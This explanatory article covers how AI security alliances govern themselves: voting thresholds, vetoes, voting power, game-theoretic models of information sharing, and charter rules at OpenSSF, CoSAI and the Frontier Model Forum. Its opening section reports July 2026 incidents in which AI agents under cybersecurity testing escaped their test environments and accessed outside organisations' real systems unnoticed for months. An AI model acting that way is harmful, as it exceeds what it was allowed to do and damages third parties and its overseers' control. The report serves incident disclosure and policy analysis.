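# How AI security alliances are governed: votes and vetoes, data sharing and disputes

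## What AI security alliances are and what their rules must settle

An AI security alliance is a standing group of three or more organisations that cooperate, under shared rules, on threats to, from or through AI systems. Most members are companies, many of which sell competing products. Members warn one another about attacks and software flaws, write common security standards, or repair software they all depend on. The alliances active in December 2026 were formed between 2023 and the summer of 2026. Their rules are usually set out in a charter, which defines the group's purpose, bodies, seats and voting rules, and in separate agreements on what members may do with each other's information.

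### The incidents of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack when they left the test environment.

That disclosure led Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, to begin searching its own test records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. When Anthropic published the report on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither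 had noticed anything.

The three incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Then a warning from OpenAI, a competitor, led Anthropic to look for such incidents, and it found all three within two days. Anthropic hardly needed the details of OpenAI's case, only the knowledge that such a thing could happen. The episode is weaker evidence for alliances, because OpenAI published its warning on its public website, and only after Hugging Face had gone public about the intrusion.

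### Why a warning is hard to give

The firm that gives a warning bears the burden, while much of the benefit goes to others. OpenAI's disclosure prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Within three days, OpenAI also faced demands for far more detail, including from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted others to be able to learn from the case (quoted in Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

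More detail would have done OpenAI more harm. A warning that other firms can act on has to describe what a model managed to do and which safeguard failed, and competitors can infer from that how far the firm's research has got. Even OpenAI's short first statement revealed that the company had an unreleased model more capable than the ones it was selling. Lawyers can also use the same statement as an admission. Detailed warnings can reveal other organisations' secrets too. Anthropic promised to publish one transcript but held back the rest for now to protect the organisations that its models had entered.

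A rival can also use a firm's disclosure to its own advantage. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed four ways in which its own incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that Anthropic had found its incidents by looking for them. The comparison may be fair, but firms will notice it when they next decide whether to disclose an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats these fears as the main weakness of voluntary information sharing. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value once participants expect it to bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Uncertainty about what the law allows firms to share makes the problem worse. Firms are also tempted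 to free ride, benefiting from what others share while sharing little or nothing themselves. Many of an alliance's rules are meant to reduce the risks a firm takes by sharing a warning, or to make it harder to withhold one.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The FMF's May 2026 brief distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people in the field often use interchangeably.

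Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust and usually happens before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority, within a set time, that a defined kind of event has occurred, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing and recovering from an incident in real time. The affected firm's own technical, legal and security teams lead it, with outside help where they need it.

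Anthropic was responding when it stopped its hacking tests in July 2026 and contacted the affected organisations. OpenAI's public statement was an unusually open form of sharing. Reporting would have meant notifying a government body.

The distinction matters when drafting an alliance's rules because linking two of these activities badly can undermine one of them. The FMF argues that firms would tell fellow members less about flaws if doing so automatically created a duty to tell a regulator. It also wants reporting duties to cover only clearly defined incidents and to leave near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, largely to voluntary channels. The FMF's members are among the firms that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties. Its point that an automatic duty would discourage sharing still holds, and a legislator who wanted broad reporting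 could address this problem by shielding what firms tell one another.

Actual schemes mix these categories. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that Nvidia had started a week earlier, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes it as a confidential channel for organisations to give the alliance details of incidents and near misses. The alliance would analyse them and notify the parties affected. SAFE's drafters call this reporting, but it need not involve a public authority, so in the FMF's terms it is mostly sharing, with some response.

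### The alliances active in December 2026

The groups differ in which of these jobs they do. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety, such as chemical, biological and advanced cyber threats, and its members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which Google announced in July 2024, mainly writes guidance. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024) reported a promise that every member would follow the same rigorous security standards. CoSAI had more than 40 partners in early 2026, according to an anonymous online profile, *CoSAI*.

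Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, helps fix flaws in widely used open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). AI models can now find these flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can fix them. Akrites gives maintainers a single response team to deal with instead of many duplicate reports, and it keeps flaws confidential while they are being fixed. If an important program has no active maintainer, Akrites takes on that role.

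The Open Secure AI Alliance develops open security tools. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 and handed it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The Linux Foundation serves as a neutral host, a non-profit that holds an alliance's money, name and legal identity for its members. It had earlier described its role as providing a neutral environment where competitors can work on shared infrastructure, as Virtualization Review noted in *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Its role as host does not settle who holds seats in the alliance.

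One standards body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), is still only a plan. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three companies first wanted federal oversight and went ahead without it when a draft White House order stalled, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

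| Alliance | Since | Host | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | None; a non-profit of its own | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Research, good practice and information sharing on severe risks |
| AI Alliance | 2023 | None at launch; IBM and Meta led it | More than 50 at launch, among them companies and universities | Open AI research, models and software, including safety tools |
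| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | OASIS, a standards non-profit | More than 40, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta | Common security guidance for AI systems |
| Akrites | June 2026 | Linux Foundation | 19 founders, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and JPMorganChase | Repair and disclosure of flaws in critical open-source software |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | Linux Foundation, since September | More than 120 in August, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face | Open tools for defending software and AI agents |
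| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Not known | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as planners | Standards for model tests, incident reports and outside auditors |

The memberships overlap heavily. Microsoft belongs to at least four of these groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia all belong to CoSAI and Akrites. But as of August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance Nvidia started, and Nvidia does not belong to the FMF.

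The table does not cover several newer initiatives. In July 2026 the White House set up Gold Eagle, a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share the software flaws that AI finds, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It is run by the government rather than its members. Experts told Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the official promises were overblown, though the group might help organisations decide what to patch first. US officials have also planned an AI-ISAC. An ISAC (information sharing and analysis centre) lets firms in one industry exchange security warnings. In February 2026 the responsible official could give no completion date, Nextgov reported in *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*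 (2026). The MOSAIC Coalition aims to put existing AI security standards into practice, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation*.

The word "alliance" in a name is weak evidence that something is one. The "Frontier AI Alliance" in Palo Alto Networks' *The AI Ecosystem Edge* is one security vendor's partner programme. More than 100 companies signed an open letter on AI-powered cyber defence in August 2026 (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*), but the letter is a pledge and has no voting members.

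### The decisions every alliance must settle

An alliance must first decide who can join, since members hear the warnings and have a say in everything else. The FMF ties membership to "frontier" models, those that outperform every model already in wide use for at least 12 months. Akrites invites organisations that contribute engineers or money. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites industry, researchers and government partners generally. A strict test keeps the group small enough for members to trust each other, but it also lets incumbents keep challengers out. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. SAFA's membership rules were still undecided that month,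 according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. Expulsion rules involve a similar trade-off. A group that cannot remove a member who leaks has little to offer the others, but an easy procedure lets a majority use expulsion against a dissenter.

An alliance's rules must also settle who pays for it. Fees from member firms fund the FMF, while Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund, supplies the seed money for Akrites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal led to the plan for SAFA, expected a testing body to need substantial funds, mostly from industry. A member that pays a large share of the budget can sway the others by threatening to leave, even if it has only one vote.

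Members must also agree on the covered information (the kinds of information the agreement applies to) and the permitted use (what a recipient may do with it). They also need a rule for publication. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to tell the public and when, but in an alliance several firms may hold the same warning and disagree about publishing it. The sender may want to keep it private, a member with exposed customers may want to alert them at once, and a software maker may ask for time to finish a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

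Two members will eventually disagree about whether one of them broke these rules, and the board, the host, an outside arbitrator or a court will have to decide. If the board decides, the accused firm may have a seat on it, alongside its competitors. SAFA's planners had not yet set out any enforcement powers when the plan became public.

### Majority, supermajority, consensus and veto

Decision rights are the rules on who may propose, vote on, block or overrule an alliance's decisions. Under a simple majority, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes. A supermajority is any higher threshold, such as two thirds or three quarters. Unanimity requires every member to vote yes. Consensus is less strict than unanimity. In standards work, it usually means that members keep talking until nobody maintains a serious objection, and silence counts as agreement. The chair often judges which objections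 are serious, and so has a lot of power that is easy to overlook.

A veto is one member's power to block a decision alone. Some charters grant it explicitly, but it can also result from the voting threshold. If a board has *n* members with one vote each and a proposal needs *q* votes, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it together, so every member has a veto when *q* = *n*.

| Board size | More than half | At least two thirds | At least three quarters | Unanimity |
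|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 2 to pass, 2 to block | 2 to pass, 2 to block | 3 to pass, 1 to block | 3 to pass, 1 to block |
| 6 members | 4 to pass, 3 to block | 4 to pass, 3 to block | 5 to pass, 2 to block | 6 to pass, 1 to block |
| 20 members | 11 to pass, 10 to block | 14 to pass, 7 to block | 15 to pass, 6 to block | 20 to pass, 1 to block |

The effect of a voting threshold depends on the size of the board. With six members, a two-thirds rule requires four votes, the same as a simple majority. With three members, a three-quarters rule requires all three votes, so every member has a veto even if the word isn't in the charter.

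Unequal votes can have the same effect. Suppose votes follow financial contributions and one firm holds 40 out of 100. Under simple majority, the others can outvote it with their 60. Under a two-thirds rule they need 67, so the large firm can block any proposal alone, though it still needs 27 votes from others to pass its own. A supermajority rule that seems to protect small members can therefore protect the largest one. The drafters must also specify what the fraction applies to, such as votes cast or total membership. If 12 members of a 20-member board vote, 7 votes are a majority of those cast but only about a third of the membership.

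How much a veto matters depends on what happens if the board doesn't reach a decision. If a warning can go out to members only after the board unanimously approves it, a single embarrassed firm can block it indefinitely. If the warning instead goes out after ten days unless the board unanimously votes to stop it, that firm needs every competitor on the board to agree to block it.

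## What models of voting and sharing predict

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to compare what a firm loses by sharing a warning with what it gets in return. Separate voting models can measure how much influence a block of votes gives its holder.

### A sharing game with six firms

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models a sharing agreement as a game among equal firms. Each firm either discloses everything it knows about attacks and flaws or conceals some of it. In the simplest example, a firm gains a fixed amount *G* from every other firm that discloses and loses a fixed amount *L* by disclosing. That loss includes staff time, damage to the firm's reputation and customers who move to a rival.

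With six firms, *G* = 3 and *L* = 5, each firm gains 5 × 3 = 15 and loses 5 if all six share, for a net gain of 10. A firm that withholds while the other five share gains 15 and loses nothing.

| Other firms that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |

In every row, a firm gets 5 more by withholding than by sharing, so a firm that considers only its own payoff will withhold no matter what it expects the others to do. If all six reason this way, each gets 0, although each would get 10 if they all shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With six firms and *G* = 3, it arises for any cost between 0 and 15. Confidentiality rules and legal protection can lower the cost of sharing, but as long as any cost remains, a firm still does better by withholding in a single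 round.

### Contribution rules and repeated dealing

An alliance can change the payoffs by giving access only to members that contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing body of security companies, does this. Under this rule, a firm that withholds gets 0, while a firm that shares gets 10 if everyone else shares too. But the rule does not get an exchange started. A lone contributor loses 5, two contributors lose 2 each, and three gain 1 each, so a new alliance needs several founders to commit at the same time. Someone also has to judge what counts as a contribution, or members will send in trivial reports to keep their access.

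Repeated dealing is another remedy. Suppose the same six firms face the choice every month, and all of them stop sharing for good once anyone withholds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a firm gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. Sharing forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 10 / (1 − δ). Withholding brings 15 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

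10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

Most firms value next month's income at far more than a third of this month's, so this condition should be easy to meet if rounds are a month apart. It is harder to meet if serious incidents are rare, because δ applies to rounds and the next one may be years away. A firm that expects to leave the alliance soon, or to pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others, also gives the future less weight.

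The calculation also assumes that the other firms notice at once when a firm withholds information. If they notice with probability *p* in each round, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2*p*). The firm then has to value the next round at least 50% as much as the present one if *p* = 0.5, and at least about 83% as much if *p* = 0.1. For AI incidents *p* could well be low, since even Anthropic overlooked its own for about three months.

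A monitor can also accuse honest firms by mistake. If it wrongly accuses an honest firm 5% of the time, six honest firms get through a round without a false accusation only 74% of the time. If one accusation ended all sharing, the sharing would last about four rounds on average. Naghizadeh and Liu use milder penalties. In their two-firm example, evidence against one firm lowers that firm's future payoff and raises the other's, so a mistake does not end the whole exchange. A more accurate monitor allows milder penalties.

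The models also show that a group of three or more firms can manage without a central monitor if members tell one another whom they suspect. The accusations will be honest only if a firm's own payoff does not depend on what it reports. That is hard to arrange among competitors, since a firm may win customers from the rival it accuses.

Naghizadeh and Liu's proof applies to firms that are "sufficiently patient" but doesn't specify how patient they must be for a given accuracy of monitoring. It also shows only that sharing *can* last. If six patient firms all expect one another to withhold, they will keep withholding, and none of them gains by being the only one to share.

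### Security spending, prices and competition

Sharing has a direct cost in the six-firm game, but Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms may withhold information even when sharing has no such cost. They modeled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security, and part of each firm's spending can also protect the other. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount, and neither firm profits from the other's breaches. Gordon and colleagues deliberately excluded such profit, an obvious motive for withholding, so they could look for subtler ones.

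If an outside body enforces sharing at no cost, both firms are better off. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own, and each unit one firm spends protects the other as much as half a unit of the other's own spending. Each firm then spends about 6.67, gets the equivalent of 3.33 from its partner, and is as secure as before for a third less money. Under other assumptions about how spending prevents breaches, security can rise or fall. In one example from the paper, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, but it saves more than it loses from the added risk.

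Without enforcement, sharing falls to zero. When firm A shares more, firm B can spend less on its own security, and B then has less to share with A. Each firm therefore does better by sharing nothing. Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the others' breach losses, minus a fixed rebate, so that every firm has a stake in the whole group's losses. The alliance would have to verify each loss and know how each member's spending affects that member's risk. Few companies would give this information to a body run by their competitors.

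Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms that sell competing products first decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing exposes a firm to leaks that put its customers off, but customers trust a firm more if they know its rival shares information with it.

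Under these assumptions, when one firm shares more, the other also shares more and invests more in security. Larger firms share more than small ones, and firms with very similar products share more than firms with distinct ones, even though they compete more closely. This is because sharing makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival raises its price and the sharing firm can then raise its own. Overall welfare still rises in the model because customers benefit from the better security. Welfare would fall if members also used the alliance to fix prices, so Gal-Or and Ghose want legislation that allows joint decisions on sharing but forbids collusion on prices.

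Firms in this model share nothing unless sharing attracts customers. An AI company's customers can see that it belongs to an alliance, but they can rarely see what it tells other members in confidence. A company could therefore advertise its membership, gain customers' trust and share very little.

*Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (Hausken, 2007) adds the strength of the attack to the earlier models. As attacks grow, two firms at first share more information and spend more on security, then do less of both. The more the firms depend on each other, the more they share and spend. In the model, firms free ride on security spending when a planner controls only how much they share, and free ride on sharing when it controls only how much they spend. An alliance that enforces a duty to share may therefore get more reports while its members' defences weaken.

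Competition discourages sharing in some models and not in others. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models competing firms that train a shared AI model without pooling their raw data. Once the firms have formed a group, each does best by contributing all its information, even though others free ride. But a firm may refuse to join because its rival could benefit more than it does.

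Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, find that sharing information can be worse than not sharing it. They study banks that jointly try to detect money laundering, but argue that the same reasoning applies to sharing information about cyber threats. If competition is intense, banks that join voluntarily understate the risks they see to avoid costly checks on their own customers. The shared detection model then becomes less accurate than the models that honest banks could build alone. In simulations, requiring banks to share everything achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, barely more than the 54% achieved without sharing. Rewarding banks for how accurately their reports matched what investigators later confirmed achieved 87%. The simulations used synthetic transactions, so the order of the three results is more informative than the exact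 percentages.

Researchers have tested few of these predictions. *Information Sharing in Cybersecurity*, a review of 82 papers, found that most used game-theoretic models. In *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, Laube and Böhme (2017) noted that many theorists assume sharing is beneficial, often without checking this empirically.

### Warnings that reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the risk that a warning reveals an AI laboratory's progress to its rivals. In the model, a laboratory has found solid evidence that its AI system can do something dangerous. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but it also reaches a rival. Because advanced projects produce such findings more often, the rival can infer that the laboratory may be ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more from this, so it stays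 silent more often than one without a lead.

In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of the warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that the competitor cannot see. With this channel, 31% of the advanced laboratories and 33% of the others report either publicly or confidentially, and the competitor speeds up after only 8% of the public warnings. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not estimates for real companies.

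In the model, rewarding laboratories for public warnings leads to more warnings, but it also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one, and rewards above a certain level increase the risk of an accident. When a laboratory's only reward is the lower risk, its voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk on average, because it would otherwise have no reason to accept a faster competitor.

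Ding's channel is confidential, but in an ordinary alliance the laboratory's competitor is often a fellow member, so a report sent to all members would reveal the laboratory's progress to the firms it worries about. To get the benefit Ding describes, the alliance would need a technical team, independent of the competitors, that receives the report and passes on only what other members need to defend themselves.

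### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed a measure based on coalitions, the groups of members who might vote yes together. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's votes. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions to which each member is critical and divides that count by the sum of all members' counts.

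Suppose one firm has 4 votes and five smaller firms have 1 each, and a proposal needs 5 of the 9 votes. The large firm is critical whenever one, two, three or four small firms vote with it, which happens in 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 30 coalitions. Each small firm is critical in two coalitions, one with only the large firm and one with the other four small firms, so the five are critical 10 times in total. The large firm's index is 30 out of 40, or 75%, although it holds only 44% of the votes.

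| Voting rule | Large firm critical | Each small firm critical | Large firm's index | Large firm can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-1-1-1-1-1, 5 of 9 votes | 30 times | 2 times | 75% | No |
| 4-1-1-1-1-1, 6 of 9 votes | 26 times | 4 times | 57% | Yes |
| 4-1-1-1-1-1, 7 of 9 votes | 16 times | 6 times | 35% | Yes |
| 4-1-1-1-1-1, all 9 votes | 1 time | 1 time | 17% | Yes |
| One vote each, 4 of 6 votes | 10 times | 10 times | 17% | No |

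Raising the threshold from 5 votes to 6 lowers the large firm's index to about 57%, because the firm now needs two partners instead of one to pass anything. It also gives the firm a veto, since the five small firms together have only 5 votes. Small members that mainly fear bad decisions may prefer the higher threshold, but the lower one suits those that mainly fear the large firm will block warnings.

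With one vote per firm and a threshold of 4 out of 6, every member has an index of 17% and nobody has a veto. If decisions must be unanimous, every member has a veto, but the index is still 17%. The index measures how members share power, not how often the board can act, so drafters should check for vetoes separately.

Weighted votes can also leave a member with no power. In 1964 the Nassau County board in New York gave its six members 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, with 58 needed to pass a proposal. A proposal passed if and only if at least two of the three largest members supported it, so the member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, could never change a result. Alliances that tie votes to fees can produce the same effect by accident.

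### The cost of unanimity

Unanimity protects each member from being outvoted, but it gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each member approves a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all members of a six-member group approve is 0.95⁶, or 74%. For 120 members, roughly the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance in August 2026, the chance is 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2%. If a proposal can pass with one dissenter, the six-member group's chance of passing it rises to 97%.

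Full agreement is more likely than the formula suggests because members do not decide independently. They talk, follow one another's lead and often object for the same reason. But a veto also gives a member a motive to object to proposals it would otherwise approve, since the others may offer it something for its vote.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that the best voting rule minimizes the sum of two costs. The external cost is the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its will, which shrinks as more votes are required and disappears at unanimity. The decision cost is the time and effort of getting enough members to agree, which rises as more votes are required. It climbs steeply near unanimity, when each remaining holdout can demand large concessions.

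In an invented example with six members, the decision cost is *k*² when a decision requires *k* votes, and the external cost is a fixed amount for each member whose vote is not required. If that amount is 4, the total cost is lowest when the rule requires two votes. At 8 it is lowest with four votes, and at 12 with all six. A simple majority has no special status in this model, and an alliance has good reason to set different thresholds for different decisions. It might let any two members send an urgent warning but require near-unanimity to widen what recipients may do with confidential data.

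Buchanan and Tullock count the harm from decisions that pass. The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1969 that a member can also lose when a decision it wants fails. If a member is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, simple majority rule gives it the best chance of getting its way. Rae's objection is especially relevant to security warnings, because doing nothing can leave other members open to attack.

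*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, examines when a group can change its existing policy if the change needs the consent of certain members, whom he calls veto players. Suppose an alliance publishes software flaws after 60 days, and three firms with vetoes would prefer 30, 45 and 50 days. Each accepts any change that brings the period closer to its own preference, so all three would accept anything between 40 and 60 days. Adding a fourth veto player that prefers 40 days would not change this range, because it would accept all of these periods too. If the fourth firm preferred 90 days instead, no change would be possible.

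How far apart members' preferences are matters as well as how many members hold vetoes. Six AI developers with similar businesses might agree on a great deal, while two firms that disagree about open models could block each other for years. During such a deadlock, the founders' rules would stay in place even if most members had come to dislike them.

### What the models leave out

Control of the agenda is one of several sources of power that formal votes don't capture. In the example with three veto players, any period between 40 and 60 days can pass. The firm that prefers 50 days can get 50 if it writes the proposal, while the firm that prefers 30 can get 41 if it does. Tsebelis accounts for this advantage, but the Banzhaf index does not, because it is calculated as if every proposal had already been made.

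A member that supplies most of the alliance's staff may have a similar advantage without any extra votes. Its engineers write the first drafts, decide which reports are urgent and explain the technical details to the board. They may do this fairly, and a small alliance may have nobody else to do the work. But the other members will often choose between options that one firm's employees prepared.

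The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if members voted independently, but dependence on one firm's chips or AI models can lead members to vote as a bloc. In the board with votes of 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, if one small firm relies on the large one for its chips and always votes with it, the two have 5 votes between them, enough to pass anything under the 5-vote rule. Under the 6-vote rule, the large firm needs two such followers. With one vote per firm and a threshold of 4, it needs three. Equal votes therefore offer more protection against this influence, though not enough if most members buy from the same supplier.

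A threat to leave can work for a member that supplies valuable reports, as it can for one that pays much of the budget. In the sharing game, if one firm's reports are worth 9 to each of the others instead of 3, the other five get 16 each when all six share, but only 7 each if that firm leaves. The firm itself would lose 10 by leaving, so the others may doubt that it means the threat. If it can get similar information from its own customers or another alliance, it loses much less by leaving, and the others have reason to give in.

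## What charters say about who decides

To tell whether one firm can win or block a vote, an outsider needs to know the number of board seats, the quorum and the number of votes a decision takes. Few AI security alliances publish all three. The fullest text comes from a related group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project that works on the security of open-source software in general. OpenSSF helped launch Akrites, and the Open Secure AI Alliance builds on its work. Companies join OpenSSF by signing its *Participation Agreement*, which contains the group's May 2024 charter and a price list for 2026.

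### Bought, elected and reserved seats at OpenSSF

A company gets a seat on OpenSSF's governing board by becoming a Premier Member, which has cost $250,000 a year since January 2026. It must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs at least another $20,000 for a company with 5,000 or more employees. General Members pay OpenSSF between $5,000 and $50,000, depending on their size. They elect one representative for every ten General Members, with at least one and at most three in total.

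Three more seats don't depend on fees. One goes to the chair of the Technical Advisory Council, which oversees the engineering work. For the second, the board itself elects a representative of the Associate Members, a non-paying class for non-profits, open-source groups and government bodies. Contributors to OpenSSF's technical projects elect someone to the third.

So at most six seats go to anyone other than a Premier Member. Premier Members, which buy their seats, have a majority once there are seven of them, with 7 seats out of 13. With 14 members, they have 14 out of 20. General Members can have at most three seats, so each has less influence as their number grows. Ten General Members of the largest size together pay $500,000 for one seat, twice the Premier price, and sixty pay $3 million for three. Ten firms with fewer than 100 employees together pay $50,000 for a seat.

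Each representative has one vote, but a group of related companies can cast no more than two, however many seats it has. The charter defines "related" by ownership of more than 50%, which covers a parent and its subsidiary, such as Microsoft and GitHub, but not a firm that depends on another's chips or AI models.

The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Half of the board members in good standing make a quorum, and a simple majority of those at the meeting decides. On a board of 20, ten members can hold a vote and six can win it. A member that has attended fewer than half of the meetings loses its vote, even if it is a large company that pays its fees. If six of the 20 lose their votes, the quorum falls to seven and four votes are enough to decide.

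Votes by email or online form are stricter, since they need a majority of all voting representatives, 11 out of 20. Under OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), not voting therefore had the same effect as voting no. The 2024 version added an exception: if a week passes without a majority, "lazy consensus" approves the proposing committee's recommendation, unless the proposal would change the charter. On a literal reading, a committee's proposal now passes with three votes for it, two against and 15 members silent. The clause keeps a busy board from stalling but gives more power to the people who write committee recommendations, and every Premier Member may appoint someone to any committee.

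A simple majority of board members in good standing can amend OpenSSF's charter, but only with the Linux Foundation's approval. The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for a fund that supports AI projects in financial services contains the same condition.

Under the charter, the board may refuse admission only on reasonable criteria that it applies equally to all, so a Premier Member cannot keep a company out merely for being a competitor. The Linux Foundation may turn away a company that owes it money. The charter has no expulsion procedure of its own and refers to the Linux Foundation's Good Standing Policy, which the participation agreement mentions in connection with unpaid fees. This arrangement may be enough for a group that publishes its code, but a group that handles secret flaws, as Akrites does, also needs a way to remove a member that leaks them.

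### Sponsors and an invited seat at CoSAI

The CoSAI (2024) charter sets out the coalition's purpose, scope, first projects and licences, but has no clauses on seats, quorum or voting. For those, CoSAI relies on the Open Project Rules of its host, the standards body OASIS. Because the sponsors adopted existing rules, they did not have to negotiate voting thresholds with one another, which probably helped more than a dozen rivals to launch together.

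The firms that pay for CoSAI also direct its technical priorities. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* allows a sponsor to have representatives on both the Project Governing Board and the Technical Steering Committee, while anyone may contribute to the technical work. According to OASIS Open's launch announcement, the board manages the "overall technical agenda" and the committee oversees the individual workstreams. The committee also advises the board and oversees releases, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024).

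Several companies share the leading posts. David LaBianca of Google was already co-chair of the board at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024), and CoSAI lists Omar Santos of Cisco as the other co-chair. In October 2024, J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic became the leaders of the steering committee. Sharing the posts makes it harder for one firm to control the agenda of both bodies, though the charter does not require it.

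In March 2025 the governing board opened the steering committee to OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security flaws. Van der Veer (2025), in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, told OWASP's leaders that the board had "unanimously agreed" to invite a representative, the first from outside the sponsors. This doesn't show that the rules required unanimity, because a board that needs only a majority can also agree unanimously, especially on a popular proposal that has no downside for any member. OWASP did not get a place on the governing board, where the sponsors decide. And because its committee seat came by invitation and not from a clause in the charter, OWASP has less to rely on if it falls out with the sponsors.

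The charter's scope clause can also affect who wins an argument. It covers the security of AI systems, including model theft and poisoned training data, but excludes misinformation, bias, phishing content and malware generation. A sponsor that doesn't want to discuss how well its models write malware can object that the subject is out of scope, without arguing against the proposal itself.

### Boards made up of members

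The operating board of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) consists of representatives from its member firms and oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. Academics, customers and governments have no seats on the board, although the FMF's tasks include sharing information with academia, civil society and government.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published more about who may join than about how its board votes. Its *Membership* criteria require a firm to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The firm must have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's release, and it must support research that includes evaluations by outsiders. It must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, so a capable developer that disputes those risks cannot join, however good its security is. Finally, a member must commit to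 funding the FMF's safety efforts for at least three years, which weakens any early threat to leave.

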